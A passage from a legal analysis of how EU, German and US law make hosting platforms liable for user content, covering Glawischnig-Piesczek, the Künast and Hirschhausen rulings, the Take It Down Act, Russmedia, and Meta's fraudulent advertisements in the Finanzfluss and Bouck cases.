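If the limit depends only on what software can do, it is much looser than it was in 2019, and a court could order the network to have a model look for everything in the table. The model would produce an answer even about the landlord, though it would have no evidence.

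A more convincing test is whether the court has already decided the claim. A judge who has found the theft accusation false has settled whether "Novak pocketed a client's forty grand" is true, so the network only needs to recognise it as the same claim. No judge has considered the claim involving the landlord. If the network used a model to decide whether that claim was true, it would be making an independent assessment, even if no employee took part. The post about Mill Street falls outside the order because it lacks the name that the court specified.

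*AGCOM*, in which an automated review could give Google knowledge, supports this reading. It would be odd to treat a model's judgment as the host's own when a claimant wants to prove knowledge, but as a search when a court orders the host to use the model. The ban also protects users, which weakens the opposing argument that a model reduces the burden on the host, whatever it has to decide. *Glawischnig-Piesczek* was partly about that burden, but reducing it does not help someone whose true post about a landlord is removed.

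An order about one statement avoids some of the false alarms that make general scanning unreliable. If 200 posts a day name Ms Novak and 50 of them repeat the accusation, a model that finds 45 of those 50 and wrongly flags six other posts has a precision of 88%, compared with 9% at the loose threshold in the earlier example. The six mistakes would still matter, because they would probably include posts defending her or reporting on the case.

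The obvious remedy is to have a person check the model's decisions, but the ruling makes that hard for courts to order. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS (2019), a research centre on internet law, courts can apparently require platforms to filter posts with software but can't require them to have employees correct its mistakes. The DSA partly addresses this for larger platforms. Users can complain when these platforms remove their posts as illegal, and the platforms may not decide the complaints by automated means alone. This helps only users who object, and only after their posts have been removed.

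The European Audiovisual Observatory records that Facebook and digital rights campaigners criticised the Court's idea of equivalent content as vague. Using a model to find such content doesn't remove the vagueness, because one model might classify a post as a paraphrase and another might classify it as a new accusation. A careful court would therefore describe the prohibited claim in its order and give examples of posts that the host should leave up.

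### Filters that have to let lawful uploads through

As Stanford CIS observed, the CJEU interpreted only the e-Commerce Directive in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* and did not consider when a filtering order would respect fundamental rights. The court addressed those rights more fully in *Poland v. Parliament* (2022), a copyright case.

Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive covers platforms such as YouTube that organise and promote, for profit, large amounts of copyrighted material uploaded by their users. A platform is liable for unlicensed uploads unless it has made its best efforts to obtain a licence and to keep out particular works that their owners have identified. After a notice, it must also remove the work quickly and make its best efforts to stop it from returning. Poland asked the Court to annul the duties to keep works out, arguing that they forced platforms to filter uploads and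 so violated freedom of expression.

The Court accepted that the largest platforms could not check uploads without automated filters, and that checking them before publication restricts expression. It still upheld Article 17 because the directive contains safeguards, including a rule that platforms must not block lawful uploads. The Court repeated the warning from *Netlog* that a filter would be incompatible with freedom of expression if it might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content.

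Yet it also held that platforms can't be obliged to block an upload if they would have to assess independently whether it was unlawful, taking account of the copyright owner's information and exceptions such as parody. These two requirements are compatible if the platform blocks only clear cases and waits for a notice about the rest, because its filter then doesn't have to recognise parodies in order to spare them. For example, YouTube could block a complete copy of a film that the copyright owner had identified, but would leave up a critic's review containing two minutes of it until the owner explained why the review was unlawful.

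If a model can reliably recognise parody, a user can argue that a filter without such a model no longer distinguishes adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads. But a copyright owner can't use the model to make the platform decide doubtful cases, because the limit on independent assessment still applies.

### Künast and the quotation she never said

German courts have gone further than *Glawischnig-Piesczek* by requiring hosts to search for copies after a victim's notice, without an earlier court order. The leading case concerns Renate Künast, a Green politician and former federal minister.

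In a television discussion in 2010, the author Thilo Sarrazin called another guest, the politician Aygül Özkan, by the wrong surname. Künast told him that integration begins with him, as a German, remembering Özkan's name. By 2015 Facebook users were sharing a picture of Künast with a false quotation saying that integration begins with Germans learning Turkish. Künast published a correction on Facebook that year, but the picture kept reappearing. Nicolaus (2026), in *Künast-Klage gegen Meta*, traces the false quotation to the 2010 exchange.

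It appeared at many addresses and in many versions, some with insults in the accompanying text. Künast reported several, and Meta deleted those but left others online. In April 2021 she sued with the support of HateAid, an organisation that helps victims of online abuse. She wanted Meta to search for the remaining versions itself.

A regional court in Frankfurt ruled for Künast in April 2022. It ordered Meta to find and delete every essentially identical version of the post, without being given the address of each one, and to pay her €10,000. Meta had argued that the technology for such a search did not exist. The court rejected this argument partly because of new technical possibilities, according to HateAid (2025). In January 2024 the Frankfurt appeal court upheld most of the ruling but cancelled the €10,000 payment.

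Künast's strongest practical argument is that Meta can search Facebook and she can't. At the latest hearing, she said that a private person could not hire 30 people to look for such posts around the world. Meta replies that software can't make the comparison alone, so the company would need moderators. If Meta is right, and the moderators would have to judge each version, the order seems to require the independent assessment that the CJEU ruled out.

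How much review a copy needs depends on what has changed. Software can recognise the same picture with a new border, and nobody needs to reconsider whether Künast said the words printed on it. But someone might lawfully post the same picture under the caption "Künast never said this". A perceptual hash would still match it, so the network would need either a moderator or a model that reads the caption. In 2022 the regional court accepted that a person might have to judge an altered caption, but still thought the duty reasonable.

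### The doctor in the advertisements

The Frankfurt appeal court applied the same approach to deepfakes in March 2025. Fabricated Facebook videos seemed to show Eckart von Hirschhausen, a doctor and television presenter, advertising weight-loss products. His lawyers complained to Meta. After Meta learned of one video, a nearly identical one remained available, and he asked for an interim injunction.

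The court granted the request in part. It held that Meta should have looked for the nearly identical video once it knew about the first, even though nobody had reported the second. The judges counted a post as having the same meaning if the text and picture were identical but the resolution, size, cropping, colour filter or border differed. They also counted posts with changed typographical characters, or with added captions that did not alter the message.

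Hash matching can handle most of that list, so those items fit comfortably within *Glawischnig-Piesczek*. Captions are again the exception. The court did not require Meta to find every fake advertisement that used Hirschhausen's face. A new video that seemed to show him recommending a heart medicine would make a different claim, and an honest programme about deepfakes might show the original fake.

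A Munich appeal court has reached a similar result under the DSA in a case about fake profiles (Gesetze Bayern, 2026). It relied on Article 6(4), which preserves courts' power to order hosts to stop an infringement. The order also covers future fake accounts at other addresses if they are identical or essentially the same, even if the victim does not complain again.

The Frankfurt cases make the victim's first notice especially important. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, a judge had found the comment unlawful and would define what Facebook had to search for. After a notice, the host has to make both decisions itself. This is easy enough if a well-known doctor reports a fabricated advertisement, but much harder if Ms Novak writes only that the accusation is false. If the network wrongly believed her, it would delete one true post under an ordinary notice rule, but perhaps thousands under a duty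 to find copies. A sensible limit would be to require the search only if the notice meets the DSA's diligent-host test.

Having a duty to search for copies is also different from knowing about each one. A court can order Meta to look for other versions without finding that it already knew about them, and whether Meta is exempt from damages for those versions would be a separate question. The distinction may matter little once an order is in force, because a host that disobeys it can be fined. WinFuture's *Das ging schief* (June 2026) reported that Meta had to pay €100,000 for deleting false statements on Facebook too late.

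### What the Federal Court of Justice has decided

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, has not decided whether Meta must search for the Künast memes. Both sides appealed to it (Schebitz, 2026, *BGH verhandelt Haftung von Facebook für Falschzitate*). The court heard the case in February 2025, then waited for the CJEU's ruling in *Russmedia*, a dispute about an online marketplace's duties under data protection law. After another hearing on 27 October 2026, it suspended the proceedings again and sent its own questions to the CJEU.

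The German judges' questions cover six points, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Rechtsstreit zwischen Künast und Facebook*. Among other things, they ask whether a social network is fully responsible under data protection law for what users publish, whether it can use the e-Commerce Directive's liability exemption, and what makes it a hosting service. After *Coyote System*, a company with a ranked feed can't assume that it has that status or that the ban on general monitoring protects it.

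In another question, the judges ask whether a host need only check similar posts automatically, or may also have to examine their content independently and by hand to see whether they are unlawful. A language model fits neither description well, because it works automatically but examines the content. If the CJEU answered "only automatically" without explaining what software may be used to decide, German courts would still have to work out whether they can require Meta to use a language model on the captions.

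A narrow answer could allow Meta to use a model to recognise the false quotation and leave up posts that correct it, but rule out any search that required deciding afresh whether a post is illegal. That would give Künast most of what she wants. Her lawyer, Chan-jo Jun, told the news outlet Correctiv that a favourable CJEU ruling would carry more weight than a German judgment because courts in other countries would follow it. Those courts would follow an unfavourable ruling too, and it could also undo the Frankfurt approach in Hirschhausen's case.

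### Identical copies under the Take It Down Act

In the Take It Down Act of May 2025, the United States also adopted a duty to look for copies, but only for intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic fakes made with AI. The Act makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms built around user content to accept removal requests. Ms Novak could use it against a fake nude picture of her, but not against the accusation of theft.

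A valid request must be signed and include contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the publication was not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". Platforms had a year to set up the procedure. Since 19 May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has been able to enforce it, with civil penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation.

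The Take It Down Act requires platforms to make "reasonable efforts to identify" and remove "known identical copies" of a reported image, but the meaning of "known" is unclear. On a narrow reading, a platform must delete only copies that its staff or systems have already found. On a broader reading, it must compute a hash of the reported image and search for matches. The words "reasonable efforts to identify" support the broader reading, because a platform hardly needs to identify a copy it already knows about, and the search would take few of a large platform's resources. Even on the broader reading, "identical" may exclude a cropped or recoloured version, which the Frankfurt court would expect Meta to find. The Act also does not expressly require platforms to block copies uploaded later.

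The duty covers only identical copies, so the platform does not have to interpret captions or decide whether two images mean the same thing. It still has to accept or reject the first request, often without a reliable way to check whether the person shown consented. The Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and gives the person who posted it no right to a counter-notice. Because the platform must act within 48 hours and faces penalties only for leaving images up, a cautious platform will usually delete. That is the right result for a real victim, but someone could also misuse the procedure to remove a lawful picture and its copies.

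What the platform knows matters less under the Act than under the DSA or the American copyright rules. The 48 hours start when a valid request arrives, even if the platform has not opened it. An automated flag on an intimate image does not start them if nobody has reported the image.

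## Russmedia: checks before publication

In December 2025 the CJEU held that an online marketplace must check some advertisements before publishing them. It derived this duty from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and held that the hosting exemption is no defence to a breach of the GDPR. By contrast, the Take It Down Act lets a platform wait for the victim's request, and even the Frankfurt courts expect Meta to search only after someone has complained.

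### The advertisement on publi24

On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a marketplace owned by the Romanian company Russmedia Digital. It falsely presented a woman, whom the CJEU calls X, as offering sexual services, and included her phone number and photographs of her. Russmedia deleted the advertisement less than an hour after X complained. But other websites had copied it, naming publi24 as the source, and X apparently could not get the copies removed.

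A court in Cluj awarded X €7,000. A second court reversed that decision because Russmedia had only hosted the advertisement, had no duty to check what users posted, and had acted quickly once it was told. This was at least a defensible application of the hosting exemption. X appealed again, arguing that the GDPR applied independently, and the Cluj Court of Appeal referred the case to the CJEU. The Romanian judges pointed out that the CJEU's earlier rulings concerned offers whose illegality became clear from information the host received after publication, whereas this advertisement was obviously unlawful from the start.

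### Why Russmedia was responsible for X's data

The GDPR places most of its duties on "controllers", meaning whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. Publishing someone's photograph and phone number online counts as processing. The anonymous advertiser was clearly a controller, and the CJEU's Grand Chamber held that Russmedia was one too.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) for December 2025 summarises the reasons. Russmedia's terms let it use, modify and translate advertisements, pass them to partners and delete them without a valid reason, so it published them partly for its own commercial purposes. It also decided how advertisements looked, how long they ran and how the site classified them. Accepting anonymous advertisements made it easier to publish X's data without her consent.

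None of these reasons depends on what Russmedia knew. In the full judgment, *Russmedia Digital og Inform Media Press* (2025), the CJEU accepted that the company had not influenced the advertisement's content or known that it was false. Under earlier case law, a joint controller need not have access to the data. A company can therefore be responsible for personal data in a post that neither its staff nor its software has examined. The CJEU reasoned similarly about control in *Coyote System* six months later.

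The advertisement also contained what the judges call sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing data about, among other things, a person's health, religion, political opinions or sex life, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A claim about someone's sex life is sensitive data even if it is false.

### Why the hosting exemption did not help

Two provisions seem to conflict. Under Article 1(5)(b), the e-Commerce Directive does not apply to questions covered by data protection law. But under Article 2(4) of the GDPR, the regulation does not affect the application of the directive, "in particular" its Articles 12 to 15, which contain the hosting exemption and the ban on general monitoring.

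The CJEU reconciled Article 2(4) of the GDPR with the exclusion in the directive by reading Article 2(4) as preserving the exemption for matters other than data protection. Russmedia might therefore be exempt from X's claim about her reputation but not from her claim about her data, even though both concern the same advertisement. On this reading Article 2(4) adds rather little, since few people would have thought that a company loses its defence to a libel claim because it has duties under the GDPR. The directive's exclusion is clearer, though, and supports the result better.

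The judges added that the GDPR's requirements could not amount to general monitoring "in any event", but did not explain why. In *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, law professor Lorna Woods (2025) notes that a marketplace may have to scan everything to find the advertisements that contain sensitive data. She contrasts this open-ended search with one for copies of known child abuse images. The directive's exclusion may make the ban on general monitoring inapplicable, but *Netlog* also rested on users' fundamental rights, which still limit how a marketplace can filter.

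The DSA does not repeat the directive's exclusion, and Woods thinks it is unclear whether this changes anything. Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU’s Russmedia Judgment*, expects the same result as under the directive because the DSA expressly leaves data protection law unaffected. That seems more likely.

### What the operator must do

Before publication, a marketplace operator in Russmedia's position must:

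- identify advertisements that contain sensitive data;
- collect and verify the advertiser's identity, and check whether the advertiser is the person the data concerns;
- refuse the advertisement if it concerns someone else, unless the advertiser proves that this person explicitly consented or that another exception applies.

The operator must also take security measures against other sites copying such advertisements and publishing them unlawfully.

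These duties apply if the operator "knows or ought to know" that users tend to post advertisements containing sensitive data. This general knowledge can be actual or constructive. In *Viacom* and *YouTube and Cyando*, a host did not lose its protection because of such knowledge, but under the GDPR, an operator that has it must design its service so that it can identify the unlawful items.

### What software can check

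A language model would easily have recognised that X's advertisement contained claims about her sex life. Other advertisements are harder to recognise because sensitive data includes facts that a reader must infer. "Carer wanted for my mother, who has dementia" reveals an illness, and a man who advertises "my husband's old bicycle" reveals his sexual orientation.

A marketplace might receive 100,000 advertisements a day, of which 1,000 contain sensitive data. A scan that finds 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would send 2,930 advertisers to an identity check, about two thirds of them needlessly, and would miss 50 advertisements. A wrong flag that leads to an identity check does less damage than one that leads straight to deletion, but some people with harmless advertisements will give up rather than upload a passport.

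Checking identity is harder because software that matches an identity card to a selfie does not show whether the advertiser is the woman in the advertisement's photographs. The software would also have to compare the advertiser's face with those photographs, and the GDPR also treats biometric data used to identify people as sensitive. An advertiser who appears in the photographs can consent to this comparison. If they show somebody else, she has not consented to the check, even though it would protect her, so the operator might need another legal basis.

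A much simpler check, sending a code to the phone number in the advertisement, would probably have protected X, because the number was hers and the code would have reached her instead of the impostor. The person who harassed Kenneth Zeran also had to publish Zeran's number, because the aim was to make strangers call it. A code alone would not satisfy the CJEU, since the operator must also collect the advertiser's identity, and it would not stop an impostor who gives their own number.

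Refusal is the easiest step to automate, because the advertiser has to prove consent. If the advertiser provides no proof, the system can reject the advertisement without assessing whether it is lawful. If the advertiser uploads a signed consent form, software can check that the form is complete but not that the right person signed it. When a daughter advertises for a carer for her mother, the mother may no longer be able to consent. The daughter would then have to rely on another exception, which a system that looks only for consent forms would miss.

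A marketplace can block programs that download its pages in bulk, but it cannot stop a person from taking a screenshot. Korpisaari thinks no design could prevent copying entirely. The CJEU did not require operators to prevent all copying. An unlawful copy does not by itself prove that the operator's precautions were inadequate, and the operator must have a chance to show that they were appropriate.

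The Romanian court had not established whether Russmedia itself had passed the advertisement to other sites. The CJEU assumed that Russmedia had not, but said that doing so would be a separate act of processing for which the company would be responsible.

### Learning about other illegal content

A host can normally stop scanning to avoid learning about illegal content, but a marketplace with these data protection duties cannot, and its scan may reveal other kinds of illegality. For example, a woman might advertise insulin left over from her diabetes treatment in a country that bans private sales of prescription medicines. The system flags the information about her health, she proves her identity, and the advertisement passes the data protection check. But the marketplace now has a record of an illegal sale. If a diligent operator would recognise it as illegal, the marketplace must remove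 the advertisement quickly or lose the hosting exemption for it, and may then be liable.

Woods also asks whether the checks could end a marketplace's neutrality and so remove its exemption from liability in other claims. Article 7 of the DSA should usually prevent this, because it protects steps a host takes to comply with EU law. *AGCOM* also protects standard checks that apply to every upload. The exemption is less certain when the marketplace selects advertisements for an identity check and then approves them one by one, because this looks more like YouTube's review of its partners. Still, it would be perverse for a marketplace to lose the exemption because it obeyed another EU law.

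A marketplace could try to limit what it knows by recording only whether an advertisement contains sensitive data. This fits the GDPR's requirement that controllers process no more data than they need. But controllers must also be able to prove that they complied, and a bare yes-or-no record is weak evidence that the system examined an advertisement properly. Keeping more detail to satisfy a data protection authority would also give a claimant more evidence of what the marketplace knew.

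### Marketplaces, or everyone?

Techdirt's *EU’s Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible...* (2025), published two days after the ruling, argues that no website in the EU can now realistically host user content.

The judgment's formal answers concern only marketplaces, and the duty to check before publication covers only sensitive data. But the reasons for treating Russmedia as a controller fit many other services. Woods notes that other sites also have broad terms, allow anonymous posts, earn advertising revenue and control what they promote. He adds that the judges seem to have listed these features as alternatives. In its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) stressed that internet users could see the advertisement only because of the marketplace, and any public post depends on its host in the same way.

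Several law firms read the ruling broadly. Fritz and Pfleger's *CJEU in Russmedia Digital* (2025) says the ruling is not limited to classified advertisements, and Lewis Silkin's *When an ad reveals too much* (2025) extends the court's reasoning about risk to advertisements on any website. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* applies the ruling to user-content platforms generally, but finds no fundamentally new principles in it. Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) describes it as a departure from long-standing case law. Both descriptions are fair, because the broad idea of a controller was old, but using it to require checks before publication was a large step.

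It is doubtful that the judges meant the same duties to apply to every post on a social network, because the result would be absurd. Someone who wrote "My sister is in hospital with pneumonia" might have to wait for her sister's consent before the post could appear. If the duties did apply that widely, Techdirt would be right, since no large network could operate that way.

LexBlog's *CJEU ruling heralded as “landmark” GDPR judgment turns on a specific set of facts* urges caution about drawing wider conclusions from such a severe breach of privacy. Korpisaari also reads the ruling narrowly and considers four facts decisive: the data was manifestly sensitive, the advertisement was obviously harmful, its author was anonymous, and Russmedia helped to spread such content for its own commercial purposes. She adds that a platform with more modest terms might not be a controller in the same way.

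The GDPR's requirement that measures be "appropriate" is a more secure limit. Whether they are appropriate depends on the risks and the cost of implementing them, among other things. A court could accept that a social network is a controller and still find a reporting button and quick removal sufficient for the post about the sister. The same test could resolve some of the doubts in Bird & Bird's *CJEU’s Russmedia decision* about whether small firms and sites with many advertisements can comply. But they have little certainty in advance, because the CJEU did not specify how much screening or identity checking is enough.

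Korpisaari also notes the paradox that a ruling meant to protect privacy encourages platforms to collect more identity documents. People who ask strangers for advice about an illness or their sexuality often depend on anonymity, and some may stop asking.

### What it means for Ms Novak

An accusation of theft is not among the sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR, and *Russmedia* did not address the GDPR's separate rule on data about criminal offences. The network would therefore probably not have to check the post about Ms Novak before publishing it. But her name and the accusation are personal data, and a controller that breaches the GDPR cannot use the hosting exemption as a defence, whether or not the data is sensitive.

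She could therefore present her libel complaint as a data protection claim. A controller must be able to show that the data it publishes is accurate, and the network cannot show that she stole €40,000. A host normally benefits when an accusation is hard to judge, but in this claim the difficulty would count against it.

The network would still have defences. The GDPR requires only reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data, and prompt deletion after a complaint may well count as one. A controller also owes no damages if it proves it was not responsible for the event that caused the harm. What the network knew and when could matter again under both rules, so her lawyer would still want its scanning records.

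### Courts and regulators after the ruling

British courts need not follow *Russmedia*. Woods cites an older Northern Irish case, *CG v Facebook*, which suggested that the hosting exemption could cover data protection claims. Within the EU, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, had already issued guidance on how the GDPR and the DSA interact. According to Woods, the guidance dealt with how the DSA affects data protection, but not with the question *Russmedia* raises of how data protection law affects the DSA.

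Claimants in the EU may not always need data protection law to overcome the hosting exemption. Rijo (2026), in *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*, reports that judges in Frankfurt denied Meta the exemption because its advertising auction and feed ranking gave it control over content. That reasoning could also defeat the exemption for libel and other claims, whereas *Russmedia* affects only claims under the GDPR.

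The CJEU may have to decide how far *Russmedia* reaches in Renate Künast's case, in which a German court has asked, among other things, whether a social network is fully responsible under data protection law for what its users publish. The answer could affect much more than fake advertisements, because political opinions are sensitive data. The GDPR has an exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, which would cover a politician's real statements but not an invented quotation. If the CJEU applied *Russmedia* to social networks in full, Meta might have to check posts that attribute opinions to politicians before publishing them.

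## Meta's scam advertisements: flagged and left online

Few of the judges in these cases had seen what a host's software recorded about illegal content. In November 2025 Reuters described internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The documents show how Meta's systems rated suspected fraudsters and what the company did with the ratings. Courts in Germany and California have ruled on whether Meta must answer for fraudulent advertisements, and two American governments have sued it using figures from the leaked documents.

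### What the documents describe

The reports, by Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham, won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes have republished them. A document from December 2024 estimated that Meta showed users "higher risk" scam ads, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, 15 billion times a day. Another document put the revenue from these ads at about $7 billion a year, or roughly an eighth of a cent per showing. A broader projection, which included ads for illegal casinos and banned goods, came to $16 billion, about 10% of Meta's revenue for 2024.

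Before advertisers bid in Meta's ad auction, Meta's systems estimate how likely each one is to be committing fraud, and Meta bans those who reach 95%. Likely scammers below that threshold can still advertise but have to pay more to win, a policy called "penalty bids". Suppose a fraudster would have bought 1,000 slots at $10 each. If the penalty raises the price to $13 and he buys only 600, users see 400 fewer scam ads, and Meta's income from him falls from $10,000 to $7,800. At the original price, those 600 slots would have brought in $6,000.

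Other rules were lenient too. Meta blocked a small advertiser for promoting financial fraud only after at least eight flags, and some big spenders kept their accounts after more than 500 strikes. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried a higher legal risk. Strictly enforced, that limit would have let the team block less than 4% of that income.

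Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents "present a selective view". He called the 10% estimate rough and said it included many legitimate ads, but he gave no corrected figure. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He defended penalty bids as a way to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and said that in tests they had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced Meta's advertising revenue. He added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. In the replies Reuters reported, he did not dispute the 95% threshold.

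### What an 80% score tells Meta

If the system correctly puts the chance that an advertiser is a fraudster at 80%, that score alone is probably not actual knowledge that an ad is illegal. A moderator who was 80% sure would hardly claim to know. The score also concerns the advertiser, while a victim usually sues over particular ads, and a fraudster may run harmless ads first to build up an account.

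Whether Meta is aware of illegality is a closer question. The EU exemption refers to illegal activity as well as illegal content, so information about what an advertiser is doing can count. Meta also has the ad itself, and a diligent business that put the odds of fraud at four to one would at least look at it. The illegality would be apparent if the ad showed a famous investor promising 30% a day, but looking at an ordinary ad for shoes might not reveal that the seller will never send them.

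Meta cannot argue that it never used the flag, because its auction uses the fraud score to raise the price. In *AGCOM*, the partner review counted against Google partly because it helped decide who could share advertising revenue, and penalty bids look similar. The comparison is incomplete, though, because Google's review examined the videos themselves, while Meta would learn little about what the ads contain from a fraud score based mainly on payment details or the age of an account.

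Wilful blindness does not fit well here because it requires a deliberate step to avoid learning the truth. Meta strongly suspects an advertiser that its systems rate as 80% likely to be running scams, but charging that advertiser more is not such a step. Meta would be taking one if it told reviewers never to open that advertiser's ads.

Penalty bids have some merit. If courts treated an 80% likelihood of fraud as knowledge, Meta might ban every advertiser with that score, including 200 honest businesses in a group of 1,000. But a company that sells advertising can instead hold an ad until the buyer proves their identity, and include the cost of that check in the price. The documents show that Meta weighed the cost of stricter enforcement against likely fines, which it expected to reach up to $1 billion.

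A low score would not prove that an ad was lawful either. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest included fake concert tickets and job offers from people posing as large technology firms. A classifier that applied those rules perfectly could still have missed most of these scams.

### The fake Finanzfluss advertisements

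Finanzfluss is a German company that explains personal finance and has 1.65 million subscribers on YouTube. From 2024, ads on Facebook and Instagram copied its name, its logo or the face of its founder, Thomas Kehl. They drew people into private chat groups that offered supposed investments. Scheibchen (2026) interviewed Kehl in *Es ist nicht mehr diese plumpe Masche von früher*. A man who had lost about €50,000 had contacted Kehl and blamed his share tips, then sent him screenshots of WhatsApp chats with an impostor.

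Finanzfluss reported more than 1,000 ads from over 300 accounts, and some took up to two months to disappear. *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) describes how Finanzfluss used Meta's brand-protection tool to report more than 250 infringements in one month. Finanzfluss also sent Meta a letter listing features the company could use to recognise fakes. Meta eventually removed what Finanzfluss reported, but new fakes appeared almost daily, and Finanzfluss had to assign a full-time employee to find them.

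These ads were unusually easy to judge. Finanzfluss does not advertise, so Kehl tells his followers that any "Finanzfluss" ad is a fraud. Meta did not have to wonder whether the advertiser had permission, as it might with a copyright match. It would still need to take some care, since a competitor might lawfully mention Finanzfluss in a comparison.

Kehl and the company behind Finanzfluss sued in the summer of 2025. They asked the Frankfurt Regional Court to stop the ads, make Meta disclose how far they had spread and what it had earned from them, and award damages. *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung* (Schebitz, 2026) explains the German law behind such claims. A company can object when strangers act in its name, and a person has rights in his name and image. These rules provided a basis for holding Meta liable if it could not use the hosting exemption.

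The court ruled for Finanzfluss and Kehl on 16 September 2026, in case 2-06 O 234/25. Some reports give the date as 17 September, when the news appeared. The News International's *Meta hit by German court ruling over fake ads* (2026) reports that the court ordered Meta to remove such content and pay damages. Rijo's account puts the maximum fine at €250,000 for each fake ad. Kehl wanted the revenue figures as a basis for his damages claim, so the final sum may depend on what Meta discloses.

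A week later the judgment was not yet final (Nicolas, *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Facebook und Instagram*, 2026). Meta was considering legal action (ZDFheute, *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Instagram und Facebook*, 2026).

### Control and knowledge in Frankfurt

Meta argued that it was a neutral host because Facebook and Instagram only provide the technical infrastructure on which others publish.

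The court rejected that defence because Meta had control over the content. It relied on *Coyote System*, under which a provider can lose its neutrality if its algorithm sets the order and conditions of display. The court applied this to Meta's auction and feed ranking. Baneke and colleagues also find Meta's position hard to reconcile with the CJEU's rulings.

Schebitz takes the judgment to mean that a platform can't simply claim it didn't know about content if it has a major influence on how that content spreads. Finanzfluss therefore did not have to prove what score Meta's systems had given any of the ads.

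Finanzfluss would have had a good case on knowledge for many of the ads anyway. Meta knew about the ones Finanzfluss had properly reported, and two months is hard to describe as expeditious. The case is harder for new ads that nobody had reported. In von Hirschhausen's case, the Frankfurt appeal court had expected Meta to look for near-identical copies after one complaint, but an ad with a new script is not a copy. The finding on control made these distinctions unnecessary.

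Meta would have a respectable argument on appeal. In *Google France*, selling ads and matching them to users' searches were not enough to make Google active. But Google's advertisers chose their own search terms, while Meta's software predicts who will be interested. According to the Reuters documents, someone who clicks on one scam ad is likely to be shown more. The fakes also included ordinary posts, which nobody pays Meta to promote. The ruling on those posts depends on feed ranking, and lawyers disagree about whether *Coyote System* extends to ranking.

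### The criticism from ITIF

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, criticized the judgment three weeks later. Johnson (2026), in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, argues that algorithms work automatically and that platforms do not review each item by hand. If ranking an ad counted as evidence of knowing its content, she writes, platforms would in effect have to know about everything illegal on their services. She would rather see governments pursue the fraudsters. She also fears that platforms will cut back on targeted advertising, which helps small businesses and charities make the most of small budgets.

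The decision was based on control, which her point about knowledge does not address. Her point is stronger as a criticism of the policy. If every auction and every ranked feed ends the exemption, the knowledge rule that EU legislators kept in the DSA will hardly matter for large platforms. The claim that platforms are unaware of what they rank fits ordinary posts better than ads, because Meta estimated the likelihood of fraud before each auction.

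The fraudsters are hard to pursue. Kehl says that outsiders can barely trace them and that they often seem to be letterbox companies in Asia. Platforms also seem able to do a lot, judging by Meta's own figures. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. After Meta asked the team to pause and then disbanded it, the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. Some of the banned advertisers may have moved to other platforms, so fraud overall perhaps fell by less.

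Johnson's concern for small businesses is fair, but Meta could keep targeted advertising and check new advertisers more carefully. Honest firms would then wait longer for their first ad to appear.

### When Meta's tools help write the ad

American courts usually treat ad delivery as protected by Section 230, so victims have focused on how Meta helps make the ads.

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, sued Meta after scammers used his likeness to advertise fraudulent cryptocurrency investments. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), Judge P. Casey Pitts of the federal court for Northern California refused to dismiss the case. Goldman, in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, quotes the judge's view that the complaint raised a factual dispute over whether Meta's advertising systems were neutral tools that anyone could misuse or had contributed to what made the ads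 illegal. The case reminded Goldman of *Goddard v. Google*, an older case in which Google kept its immunity even though it had allegedly suggested improvements to fraudulent ads.

*Bouck v. Meta* came before another judge of the same court, Richard Seeborg. The plaintiffs had clicked on ads that led to WhatsApp groups, where supposed advisers urged them to buy shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. The buying raised the price, and the organisers allegedly sold their own shares at the peak. American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* reports that investors say they lost more than $300 million and that US prosecutors have charged seven people in China.

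The plaintiffs blamed three of Meta's tools, which Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, describes:

- Flexible Format chooses the images, layout and placement that Meta predicts will work best.
- Dynamic Creative recombines an advertiser's pictures, text and buttons into different versions for different viewers.
- Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new text and alter images.

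A platform loses Section 230's protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. On 24 March 2026 Seeborg held that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Meta did this. A Reuters journalist had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool to make an ad about earning 10% a week, and the tool had added an offer of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg reasoned that Meta creates such language even if scammers inspire it.

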